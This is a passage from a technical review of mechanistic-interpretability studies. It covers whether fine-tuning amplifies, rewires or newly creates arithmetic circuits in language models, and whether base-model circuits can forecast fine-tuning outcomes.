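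The Vicuna result is a reason for caution in forecasting. Vicuna-7B uses nearly the same circuit as Llama-7B and started from the same weights as Goat-7B, yet it improved by only one point. Nothing in the base circuit indicated that training on arithmetic expressions would help with boxes and that training on conversations would not. The study compares models before and after fine-tuning, and Prakash and colleagues knew which models had improved before they looked for the reason. They suggest that we can study a fine-tuned model to learn how the base model attempts a task it does badly, whereas our team needs to infer the effects of fine-tuning from the base model.

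### Finding the step that improved

To find out where in the chain Goat-7B does better, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching runs one model on two inputs, but this method runs both Llama-7B and Goat-7B on the same text about boxes. The researchers then replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in Goat-7B and checked whether Llama-7B's accuracy rose.

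Copying the outputs of Goat-7B's value fetchers into Llama-7B made Llama perform as well as Goat. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. If fine-tuning had changed how these heads encode information, the copied outputs could easily have produced nonsense. Llama's ability to use them is evidence that the two models still encode information in the same way, as amplification predicts.

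The method is less precise about the source of the improvement. A head's output depends on earlier computation, and the value fetchers come last in the chain, so copying their outputs also brings over any improvement in the earlier heads and the MLPs. The experiment shows that the improvement is present by the time the value fetchers write their output, but not that fine-tuning improved those heads themselves. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the added heads and better encoding in the shared ones contribute. The method also requires a finished fine-tuned model, so a forecaster can use it only to check a prediction afterwards.

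### What pretraining supplies

For addition, the main evidence for this view concerns how pretrained models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of the held-out sums right. The same network trained on the same sums from random weights got 94.44% right, even with ten times as many passes through the data.

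The two networks also worked differently. The one trained from scratch was never off by more than 2, because it had learned to estimate the size of the sum but not to determine the last digit. The fine-tuned model did both, using Fourier features (the repeating waves behind the circles of the previous section). Filtering the fast waves out of its attention and MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 27%, while filtering out the slow waves, which give the rough size, reduced it to 6%.

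These waves are already present in the number embeddings, the vectors with which a pretrained model first represents each number. To test whether the embeddings matter, the researchers trained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, froze them and started all the other layers from random weights, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds and learned much faster.

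This is strong causal evidence that something from pretraining affects how well a model learns to add, but it only partly supports amplification. All the heads and MLPs in that small network started out random, so training must have built the adding mechanism from nothing. The network inherited only a good way to represent numbers. In GPT-2-XL the other layers were pretrained too, but Zhou and colleagues did not map an addition circuit there before fine-tuning, and Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann found no clear division of labour between attention and MLPs in the base model. Fine-tuning may therefore have built much of the adding mechanism in the large model as well. However, GPT-J and Phi-2 provide evidence for amplification, because their later layers showed the same waves without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained four solved examples.

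The comparison between fine-tuning and training from scratch explains a known outcome. The experiment with frozen embeddings comes closer to circuit-guided training, because the researchers carried one identified part of a base model into a new run and compared the result with a run that lacked it. A team could also easily inspect its model's embeddings before training, but it should not expect to learn the size of the gain from them. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, the same waves appeared, but validation accuracy reached only 74.58%. Multiplication with products up to 10,000 is harder than addition with sums up to 520, and the embeddings alone do not show how much harder. The 99.74% result on addition is also little evidence about larger numbers, because the training set covered about 80% of all pairs of numbers in the range.

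### Thin wrappers over old skills

Amplification also implies that fine-tuning leaves old mechanisms in place, even when the model seems to have lost a skill. Jain and colleagues tested this in small models whose skills they knew beforehand. They made some with Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, pretraining teaches a model to count letters in a string, mostly the a's. Fine-tuning then teaches it to count the b's. The researchers constructed some of the fine-tuning data so that each string had exactly one more b than a. On these strings, the model can count the a's and add 1. They call a small addition like this a wrapper. Counting a's is only "weakly relevant" to the new task, because this method fails on ordinary strings. A capability that gives the right answer on all strings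 is "strongly relevant".

What the model learned from fine-tuning depended on its pretraining. If b had been the letter to count in only 1 of 1,000 pretraining examples, the fine-tuned model did well only on rigged strings. The model learned to count b's properly if b had been the letter to count more often, even when most of the fine-tuning strings were rigged.

The models that had learned the shortcut still had the old ability to count a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and worsened the counting of b's. Simple classifiers could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activations.

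The researchers then trained the models on the original task again to see how fast the skill returned. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models with a strongly relevant capability recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. A control model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The advantage over the control was therefore modest in the weakly relevant case, where the wrappers occurred.

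Jain and colleagues found a similar result in more realistic models, which write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists. After one fine-tuning procedure, 12% of the stories still had a twist, and 30 steps of retraining raised this to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

Later work has found similar patterns in other skills. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that post-training tunes a mechanism from pretraining. It cites a study in which models became better at using information from the prompt largely by reusing mechanisms they already had. In another study it cites, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer, bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it.

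Wrappers would make it harder for our team to forecast transfer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the second number in every training sum is one more than the first, as in 7 + 8 or 31 + 32. A model that can already double numbers could learn to double the first number and add 1. It would do very well on held-out sums of the same kind and fail on 7 + 12. The base circuit for doubling would be intact and more active than before, so someone who checked only for amplification would find it and could wrongly conclude that the model had improved at addition in general.

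Jain and colleagues mostly compared models before and after fine-tuning, but they also deliberately varied how relevant the old skill was. Their explanation therefore can't be fitted to any outcome as easily as one drawn from a single finished model. However, they did not publish predictions in advance, and their approach is hard to apply to a model like Pythia. Nobody has a list of Pythia's capabilities, and they count a capability as relevant if fine-tuning can turn it into correct answers, which a team can find out only by fine-tuning. The results also depend on a low learning rate. At a higher rate, and with no rigged strings, the compiled models did change what they attended to.

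### Training only the heads found beforehand

A more practical test is to find the arithmetic components in the base model and train only those. Zhang, Wan and colleagues did this with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024). They wrote 10,000 short sentences that require a sum, kept those that the model completed correctly, and paired each with a version that requires no sum. For example, they changed "42 plus 34 is equal to" to "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They then used path patching to measure how much each attention head and MLP affected the score of the right answer.

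Fewer than 5% of the heads mattered much. They attended mainly to the numbers and the operator, and the MLPs after them moved the result towards the right answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads and MLPs with averages from the sentences without a sum, accuracy fell by around 70%. The same components mattered on other data, including a public set of word problems. But as with 7 + 12 and 7 − 12, both versions contain the same numbers, so the search could have missed heads that only fetch the numbers.

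They then fine-tuned only the selected components. They report that training as few as 32 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads, about 1% of its weights, improved mathematical ability as much as full fine-tuning, and sometimes more. Performance outside mathematics suffered much less than it usually does with full fine-tuning.

This study has the clearest claim in this section to the grade of circuit-guided training, because the researchers chose the heads using only the base model. Matching full fine-tuning does not by itself show that the choice of heads was responsible, since Wang and colleagues also matched it with LoRA at rank 32. The relevant comparison is with 32 random heads. The milder side effects are similarly ambiguous, because any method that leaves 99% of the weights unchanged should do limited damage elsewhere.

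Even if the choice of heads explains the result, we still don't know what those heads do after training. Zhang, Wan and colleagues updated all four of each head's weight matrices, which determine where it attends and what it copies, so a head could have taken on a different function. Because they trained only 32 heads, fine-tuning could not recruit others, and we can't tell from their experiment whether ordinary fine-tuning would have concentrated on the same 32.

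### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Reinforcement learning seems especially suited to amplifying what a model can already do, since it can reward only answers that the model already produces. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked for signs of this amplification inside models. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each before and after further training on mathematics. The starting models had already had supervised fine-tuning. Three were then trained with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new answers as it trains, and the fourth with DPO.

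The researchers let each model solve problems from three collections and scored its edges by attribution patching. In their version, the reference point is an edge set to zero, not its value on a corrupted prompt:

score ≈ −O · ∂L/∂H

O is the sender's output, H is the receiver's input, and L is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the opening part of its own solution. Three numbers summarise the scores. Activation intensity is their average size, entropy measures how varied they are, and kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores.

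After online reinforcement learning, intensity and entropy mostly rose and kurtosis mostly fell. With half of the average solution length included, intensity rose by only 2% to 20% in the DeepSeek-Math and Mistral pairs, depending on the problems. Kurtosis changed more, falling from 303 to 189 in the DeepSeek-Math pair on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The rise in intensity suggests amplification, but the fall in kurtosis does not fit uniform amplification, since multiplying every edge's score by the same factor would have left kurtosis unchanged. Kurtosis fell because weak edges gained relative to the strongest ones. Zhang, Hao and colleagues think that the variety of solutions a model tries during training activates pathways it had hardly used. Their measures cannot show whether those pathways still do what they did before, because a score measures an edge's importance, not its function.

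There were exceptions. When the researchers included only the first 3% of the average solution length, intensity fell in the DeepSeek-Math pair on two of the three problem sets, and kurtosis rose in the Mistral pair on all three. The DPO pair showed no clear trend in intensity. Its kurtosis fell in every comparison, but its entropy fell on college mathematics for all but the shortest excerpts.

The choice of problems limits the study more than these exceptions do. It includes only problems that both models in a pair solved, so it excludes those that became solvable through reinforcement learning, which a forecaster would also need to know about. Each model also processed its own solutions, so some of the difference between the models may come from differences in the text.

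The behavioural study *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before this training, the model solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. But 2,000 further training steps, after progress had apparently stopped, raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the study describes as a real gain in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly selects among reasoning patterns from pretraining and improves them, and that both effects depend strongly on the pretraining data and the training problems.

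*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes an opposing "new-knowledge" view. Its supporters cite tasks where reinforcement learning produced behaviours the base model had lacked, such as checking its own work. The survey calls the question open.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that there is no general rule for what reinforcement learning does, because the outcome depends on the state of the base model. Qu proposes measuring two things before training: how often the model produces a complete correct solution in many attempts, and whether it can carry out each step in isolation. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning should amplify its existing ability. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, it may learn nothing. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some that had mastered every step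 failed to improve because they never produced a full solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps then made large gains possible.

Qu's protocol has the form of a forecast because it requires all measurements and classifications before anyone sees the results of training, but it relies on the model's answers rather than on circuits. It also needs care with arithmetic because, as Qu points out, a model that makes enough attempts will sometimes be right by accident when there are few possible answers. In our team's problems within 300, a model that can only roughly estimate 212 − 87 could reach 125 in 64 attempts without having a subtraction procedure that training could strengthen.

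## The view that fine-tuning rewires old components into new circuits

Wang and colleagues think that earlier researchers found amplification because they chose tasks the model could already do. GPT-2, for example, gets about 98% right on indirect object identification, a test in which "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In the study by Prakash and colleagues, Llama-7B already solved two thirds of the box problems, and the fine-tuning data contained no such problems. If a model can already do a task, it has a working mechanism that training may only need to strengthen, but a model that mostly fails may need a different kind of change.

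On tasks that their models mostly failed, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning kept most of the heads and MLPs but changed many of the connections between them. If fine-tuning usually works this way, our team could predict from a base circuit which parts the fine-tuned Pythia will use, but not how it will connect them. The connections probably matter more for what the model can do.

### Circuits at successive checkpoints

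The researchers gave Pythia-1.4B five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions such as y = 5x + 201. They divided addition and subtraction into five ranges, from numbers within 100 to numbers within 500. The base model's accuracy ranged from 10% on sums within 500 to 47% on sums within 100. Full fine-tuning raised it to between 64% and 100%. On sums within 300, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.2%. The runs were short, with about 500 weight updates for sums within 300 (4,000 training problems, each seen four times, in batches of 32).

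For most of the analysis they trained with LoRA. They searched for a circuit in the base model and at ten later checkpoints, scoring the edges with EAP-IG and keeping the top 5%. They then calculated a change rate, once for edges and once for nodes:

change rate = (1/n) · Σ (Δsₜ / S₀) × 100%

Here n is the number of intervals between checkpoints, Δsₜ is the number of edges (or nodes) that enter or leave the circuit during interval t, and S₀ is the number in the base circuit. For example, if a hypothetical base circuit has 1,000 edges, and 300, 100 and 50 edges change in three successive intervals, the change rate is 15%.

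Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes on addition and subtraction, on sequences, and on least common multiples. Some of this gap is automatic, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. The circuits changed less from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy levelled off. Most of the added nodes were in the middle and later layers, most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

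Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and under AdaLoRA and IA3, two other methods that train few parameters. Two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, showed the same pattern on addition and subtraction, and OPT-6.7B had the highest change rates. The result is therefore not peculiar to LoRA or Pythia. But the researchers used the same circuit search and the same formula every time, so these repetitions don't test whether the search or the formula exaggerates the change in edges.

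All of this evidence comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning, with some checkpoints in between. A team could still use the pattern to predict that fine-tuning will change its next model's early layers little and its middle layers a lot, without looking for a circuit in that model.

### Giving more capacity to the layers that changed

Wang and colleagues put their finding to practical use in a method called CircuitLoRA. It works as follows:

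1. Find the circuit in the base model.
2. Fine-tune the model and find the circuit again.
3. Add up the edge changes in each layer and select the five layers with the most.
4. Go back to the base model. Attach LoRA matrices of rank 32 to those five layers and of rank 8 to the other 19.
5. Fine-tune this model.

As a control, they also gave the higher rank to five layers chosen at random. A second control, plain LoRA at rank 16, trains more parameters than the other two LoRA versions (0.88% of the model against 0.72%). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

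| Task | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Plain LoRA, rank 16 | Five random layers | Five layers with most edge changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract within 100 | 46.9 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| Add/subtract within 200 | 24.9 | 90.5 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 90.4 |
| Add/subtract within 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Add/subtract within 400 | 12.2 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Add/subtract within 500 | 9.9 | 63.6 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
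| Multiply/divide | 39.75 | 95.75 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 15.7 | 91.5 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 100 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

The selected layers beat the random ones in every row and in nine other comparisons at higher ranks. Within 300, the difference is 5.2 points, or about three standard errors with 1,000 test problems. So the location of the edge changes probably gives some indication of where extra capacity helps.

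The size of the advantage is less certain. On addition and subtraction, the selected layers trained at a higher learning rate than the rest (0.0004 or 0.0005 against 0.0003), and the researchers do not say whether the random layers did too. They also used the same held-out problems to find the circuits and to measure accuracy. They describe each accuracy as the mean of five runs, but the figures look like single runs. The multiplication and division test has 400 problems, so the accuracy of a single run must be a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, while a mean of five runs could be any multiple of 0.05. All nine trained results for that task are multiples of 0.25. If these are single runs, they do not show how much of the advantage would remain with a different random seed.

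Step 2 is the main problem for a forecaster, because the algorithm needs the circuit from after fine-tuning. By the time our team could apply it, the run they wanted to predict would be over. CircuitLoRA thus identifies where a finished run made its changes and uses that information to improve a second run. For two-step problems, the researchers also tried choosing layers from the circuits of the separate operations, with some success. A version that selected the layers from the base circuit alone would be a real test of circuit-guided training.

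CircuitLoRA's success also doesn't show that the selected layers do the arithmetic. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were mostly not those with the most causally important components, so a layer can change a lot without mattering much to the task. This doesn't conflict with CircuitLoRA's results, because Li, Sen and colleagues measured changes in activations, while CircuitLoRA counts changes in edges.

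### What was the base circuit a circuit for?

Before fine-tuning, the circuit for addition and subtraction had a faithfulness of 77.5%, and the circuits for the other four tasks were above 80%. The 77.5% seems to refer to sums within 100, where Pythia gets 47% right. In the larger ranges, where it gets 10% to 25% right, faithfulness was still above 70%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method finds good circuits whether or not the model is good at the task. They may be right, but a circuit can hardly be called a circuit for addition if most of the answers it reproduces are wrong.

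The corrupted prompts change only the operation, so an edge gets a high score if it carries something that differs between 212 + 87 and 212 − 87 and affects the output. Suppose Pythia has learned only that sums are larger than differences, and outputs a number near 300 for the first problem and near 100 for the second. The edges that carry the plus or minus sign to the later MLPs would then score highly, and together they could form a faithful circuit that only chooses between a large and a small answer.

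After fine-tuning, the sign determines whether the model answers exactly 299 or exactly 125, so the same search now finds the edges that matter for an exact answer. Many edges would differ between the two circuits even if the base model already had the connections needed for exact addition but they were too weak to influence its answers. This reading is a conjecture, since the researchers did not test what the base circuit computes, but it fits their results about as well as rewiring does.

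The researchers tested whether the base circuit was stable. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, then searched for the circuit again and compared its edges with those of the original. Pythia's circuits stayed much more similar than those of a network with random weights. The base circuit therefore reflects something Pythia learned in pretraining, but a circuit for guessing the rough size of an answer would also pass this test.

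Another common check is to remove the circuit and see whether the model gets worse, but this also works badly on weak models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, through pretraining. The model's accuracy on addition stayed near chance for most of that time, so removing components could barely lower it. Our team could learn more by searching for circuits separately on the problems that Pythia solves and the ones it fails, although some of the 18% it solves will be lucky guesses. If the fine-tuned circuit resembled the one for the solved problems, that would suggest fine-tuning had extended an existing method to more problems.

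### New connections or stronger old ones

Even a circuit for real addition could lose and gain edges without any rewiring. An edge's score is a difference in the sender's output multiplied by the receiver's sensitivity, so the score rises if either factor grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a circuit keeps the top three edges, which score 10, 8 and 6, while a fourth scores 5. Fine-tuning doubles the fourth edge's score to 10 and leaves the others unchanged. The fourth edge now replaces the third, and the change rate includes one addition and one removal. But the third edge has not changed, and the fourth has only been amplified, since it carries the same information as before with more effect.

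*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka et al., 2026) tried to separate these possibilities in three pairs of models, each a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that a famous footballer plays basketball, and the models had to choose between the prompt and what they had learned in pretraining. Instruction tuning greatly reduced how often the models went along with a short false statement, from 65–87% of cases to 22–37%.

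Mostly the same attention heads were responsible before and after tuning. The overlap between the two sets of important heads (the number they share divided by the number in either) was between 0.60 and 0.82, and only two or three heads in each model pair switched between favoring the prompt and favoring memory. Suppressing or amplifying the heads moved the answers in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. The top 50 edges overlapped less, between 0.39 and 0.61. The lowest figure was for the Qwen pair, where 22 of the 50 edges were replaced after tuning. But the ranking of all the edges stayed similar, so the researchers think that edges of middling importance moved into the top 50. They call the overall result gating, meaning that tuning strengthened or weakened the same heads.

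This is good evidence that many top edges can change while the heads keep their roles. It does not refute Wang and colleagues, partly because Pandere and colleagues classify a change as gating whenever the heads stay the same, whatever happens to the edges. By that rule, the arithmetic result would count as gating with rewired edges. The base models could also already do both things the task required, and the original objection was about tasks like that.

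Two other papers suggest how much a circuit's edges can vary for reasons other than training. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how an earlier number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate, using EAP-IG and the same 5% cut-off. Base and instruction-tuned models shared about 65% of their edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66% to 71%, so instruction tuning made only slightly more difference than a change of prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 searches in one unchanged GPT-2 model, on one task but with different search settings. The searches selected 464 different edges in total, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Wang and colleagues kept their settings fixed, so their results should be less noisy, but some of their change rate may still have nothing to do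 with training.

Different edges can also implement the same calculation. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines 29 small transformers that add and subtract almost perfectly. They all use the same algorithm, but the heads that carry out each step and the routes that carry the results differ between models. A forecaster needs to know the algorithm to predict whether a skill will transfer, and a list of changed edges does not show it.

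Tracking individual components and showing that they connect to different components over time would give more direct evidence of rewiring. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for subject-verb agreement during pretraining. Early in training, the relevant neurons pass agreement information through an attention head in layer 15. Later, a head in layer 13 takes over, and most of the neurons start writing to or reading from that head instead. The same analysis should be possible for the neurons Pythia uses at the equals sign, before and after fine-tuning.

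The evidence supports only a fairly modest claim, that when Pythia learns to add, the ranking of its edges changes considerably and the set of heads and MLPs changes less. The conference summary by Wang and colleagues refers to changes in both the strength and the pattern of connections, but we cannot determine from their data how much each changed.

### Is there evidence of a wholly new mechanism?

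Fine-tuning might also create a function that no component of the base model performed. To show this, researchers would have to identify the function in the fine-tuned model, demonstrate that the model's answers depend on it, and search the base model thoroughly without finding it. No one seems to have done this for arithmetic fine-tuning.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make the boldest claim in a neighbouring area. In *Thinking Sparks!*, they report that new, specialised attention heads emerge when models are trained on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. They call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the circuit after training but did not before. About two thirds of the old heads and all the old MLPs also stayed in the circuit. However, they built each circuit from the way the model began its own answers, such as "To determine ..." before training and "Okay, so I have this problem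 ..." after it. Some of the emergent heads may therefore reflect the new style more than mathematics.

Their ablations are also hard to interpret. Switching off emergent heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 2024 competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. In another model, removing about ten emergent heads brought scores close to zero, but removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions had the same effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Such a collapse shows that the model can't function without those heads, but it is little evidence of what they do.

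One experiment by Park and colleagues supports amplification. In the model from before reinforcement learning, they halved the output of heads that had emerged early in that training. The model's competition score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its score on another set of problems rose from 56% to 63%, so the heads were evidently already affecting its answers. Park and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly re-optimises existing pathways. For a task outside arithmetic, *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) describes mechanisms as absent from a base model because a predicted circuit contains extra nodes. However, a node can be missing from a circuit and still perform its function weakly.

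The closest thing to a new mechanism for addition is in a small network to which Zhou and colleagues gave pretrained number embeddings. Its other weights were initially random, so it was not a fine-tuned base model. Their results for base models favour the view that the mechanism exists before fine-tuning. When GPT-J and Phi-2 saw four solved examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10, so even their wrong answers usually had the correct last digit.

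Another approach is to look for new features in the activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 2,000 school word problems. He compared its activations before and after, both directly and through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In layer 22, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.968 for the activations but 0.708 for their feature descriptions.

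This is weak evidence for a new mechanism, although it looks like a hidden reorganisation. A feature in this autoencoder counts as active only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the activation can switch it on or off. The dictionary also comes from the model before fine-tuning and stays fixed, so if training had created a new feature for carrying, for example, it would appear only as a mixture of old ones. The features that switched were not especially arithmetical. In layer 22 the largest group related to computer code, and in layer 7 half had no apparent connection to the task. Chopra did not trace an arithmetic circuit, so the study does little to settle the question.

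A crosscoder avoids the fixed dictionary by learning one from both models together, so it can include features that only the fine-tuned model has. However, according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), many features that seem exclusive to the fine-tuned model may be products of the method. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders favour shared features and rarely pick up the ones specific to fine-tuning. A researcher who found a new arithmetic feature this way would still have to show that it affects the answers, and failing to find one would not rule one out.

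Carrying would be a good test case, because Baeumel and colleagues could not find the components that perform it in base models. A team could fine-tune a model on sums with many carries, locate a component that represents the carry, and check whether that component or any other already represented it in the base model.

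## The view that a forecast needs the first steps of training

If fine-tuning will create a new component for carrying digits, a search of the base model cannot find it. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang make this a general objection to forecasts from base circuits. Interpretability methods describe what a model's current weights do, but someone about to fine-tune the model needs to know what its weights will do after training. Researchers can find the circuit for a new skill only after the model has learned it, when training is already over.

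The search ranks components even when the model gets most problems wrong, but the ranking can then be misleading. Someone who trains only the top-ranked components may freeze parts that the model needs in order to learn.

The three researchers propose a probe run, a very short piece of fine-tuning that shows which way the weights start to move. They use that direction to estimate the final circuit. If this works, our team could forecast which components will matter, but only after a small part of the training.

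### Do base circuits go out of date?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, tested the first half of this argument. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on one task at a time, together with a set of general science questions meant to preserve the models' other abilities. They searched for the task's circuit repeatedly during training, treating each weight matrix as a node, and measured how far it had moved:

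circuit distance = Σ |effect of the edge now − its effect in the base model|

The researchers sum over all edges and rescale the result for each task. The measure has no cut-off, so it avoids one problem with Wang and colleagues' change rate. Like that rate, though, it cannot distinguish a new connection from an existing one that has strengthened.

The circuits moved on every task. For Mistral-7B on problems such as (2 − 8) − 4, the distance was 1.67 for the attention matrices and 0.67 for the MLP matrices (in units of 0.00001). More surprisingly, circuits also moved on three language tasks for which the researchers kept only examples the model already answered correctly. The attention distances for these tasks were 0.80 to 1.06, about half to two thirds of the arithmetic figure. A circuit for another task moved almost as far when the researchers left all other tasks out of the training,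 so the science questions did not cause the movement.

It is harder to say how much of this movement is real. Accuracy on the examples that the model had already mastered fell by 3 to 7 points, so training was disturbing a working skill. The researchers also don't report the distance between circuits found in two searches of the same unchanged model. When they searched for the arithmetic circuit with two random samples of problems, the rankings of the attention edges had a correlation of only 0.45, so noise in the search may account for part of the 1.67.

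Chen and colleagues conclude that attention circuits, which they associate with skills, change easily, while MLP circuits, which they associate with facts, mostly stay the same. That would be fairly encouraging for our team, because the MLPs produce the answer to an addition problem. But attention has far more matrices and edges than the MLPs, so adding up the changes over all edges would tend to give a larger total for attention anyway, unless the researchers divided by the number of edges.

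Their experiment on circuit-guided training bears more directly on forecasting. They compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B:

- training all the weights;
- training only the 800 matrices that mattered most in the base model;
- training 800 matrices chosen at random, with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

On arithmetic, training only some of the matrices worked better than training everything, but matrices from the base circuit did no better than random ones. Across nine circuit sizes, from 500 to 4,000 matrices, accuracy was 71% to 76% with the base circuit and 72% to 75% with random choices. Training fewer weights may help whichever weights they are, which makes it harder to credit the choice of heads for the success that Zhang, Wan and colleagues had with 32 heads of Llama 2.

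When Chen and colleagues chose the matrices from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model, arithmetic accuracy improved substantially. That choice uses the outcome of fine-tuning, so it isn't a forecast, but the improvement suggests that location matters and that the base model's circuit was a poor guide to it. The results need some caution because the researchers write that arithmetic accuracy never exceeded its level before fine-tuning, but elsewhere report a 33-point gain on the same task and model.

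### From an attribution score to a forecast

The method of Chen, Zhu and Wang starts from attribution patching, which multiplies a component's difference in activation between the two prompts, d, by the gradient, g. Both depend on the model's weights θ, so the score does too:

E(θ) = d(θ) · g(θ)

Now suppose that training changes the weights by a small amount δ. To a first approximation, the new score is

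E(θ + δ) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · δ

where S is the sensitivity of the score to the weights. By the product rule,

S(θ) = (∂d/∂θ) · g + d · (∂g/∂θ)

The first term covers changes in the component's own response. For example, training may widen the difference between its responses to a plus sign and a minus sign. The second term covers changes in how strongly the rest of the model uses the component's output.

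The second term lets the method anticipate some rewiring. Suppose a neuron already distinguishes addition from subtraction, but no later layer uses its output. Its gradient is zero, so its score is zero and a search of the base model misses it. If the first training steps start to connect it to later layers, its sensitivity is nonzero. A component that neither distinguishes the prompts nor affects the output is a harder case, because both terms are zero at the start.

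The researchers next find δ by training once on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Each of their arithmetic tasks has 10,000 training problems, so they use about 100 for this step.

A full run goes much further than that. The researchers assume that it continues in the same direction and ends near θ + Kδ, where K is a number that they have to choose. The total change in the score is then the sum of many small changes along the line, which they approximate by averaging the sensitivities at its two ends and multiplying by the distance (the trapezoidal rule):

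E(final) ≈ E(θ) + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + Kδ)] · Kδ

They do this for ten random values of K and average the results. To avoid computing second derivatives, they estimate (∂g/∂θ) · δ as the difference between the component's gradients in the probe model and the base model.

A simpler method may give much the same result. One could add K times the probe run's weight change, δ, to the base weights, θ, and use ordinary attribution patching to score the components of the resulting model. The formula approximates this method because S is the gradient of E, so the exact sum of the changes along the line is E(θ + Kδ) − E(θ). The researchers did not include this method in their ablation, so we can't tell whether the derivation adds anything to the extrapolation itself.

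### A toy example

Take a component whose score depends on a single weight w, with invented formulas for its activation difference and its gradient:

d = 2w and g = 0.5 + w

In the base model, w is 0.1, so d is 0.2, g is 0.6 and the score is 0.12. The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4.

The probe run raises w to 0.11, so δ is 0.01. The score in the probe model is 0.22 × 0.61, or about 0.134, almost the same as before.

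With K = 40, the extrapolated weight is 0.1 + 40 × 0.01 = 0.5. The sensitivity there is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the average of the two sensitivities is 2.2. The forecast is

0.12 + 2.2 × 0.4 = 1.00

This equals the true score at w = 0.5 because the sensitivity in this example rises in a straight line, which it would not do in a real network.

Suppose a second component has a score of 0.5 that training does not affect. It ranks above the first component in the base model (0.5 against 0.12) and in the probe model (0.5 against 0.134), but below it in the extrapolated forecast. If training takes w to 0.5, only the forecast ranks the two correctly. But if w stops at 0.15, the first component's true score is about 0.2, and the rankings from the base and probe models are correct instead.

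### Does training keep to its first direction?

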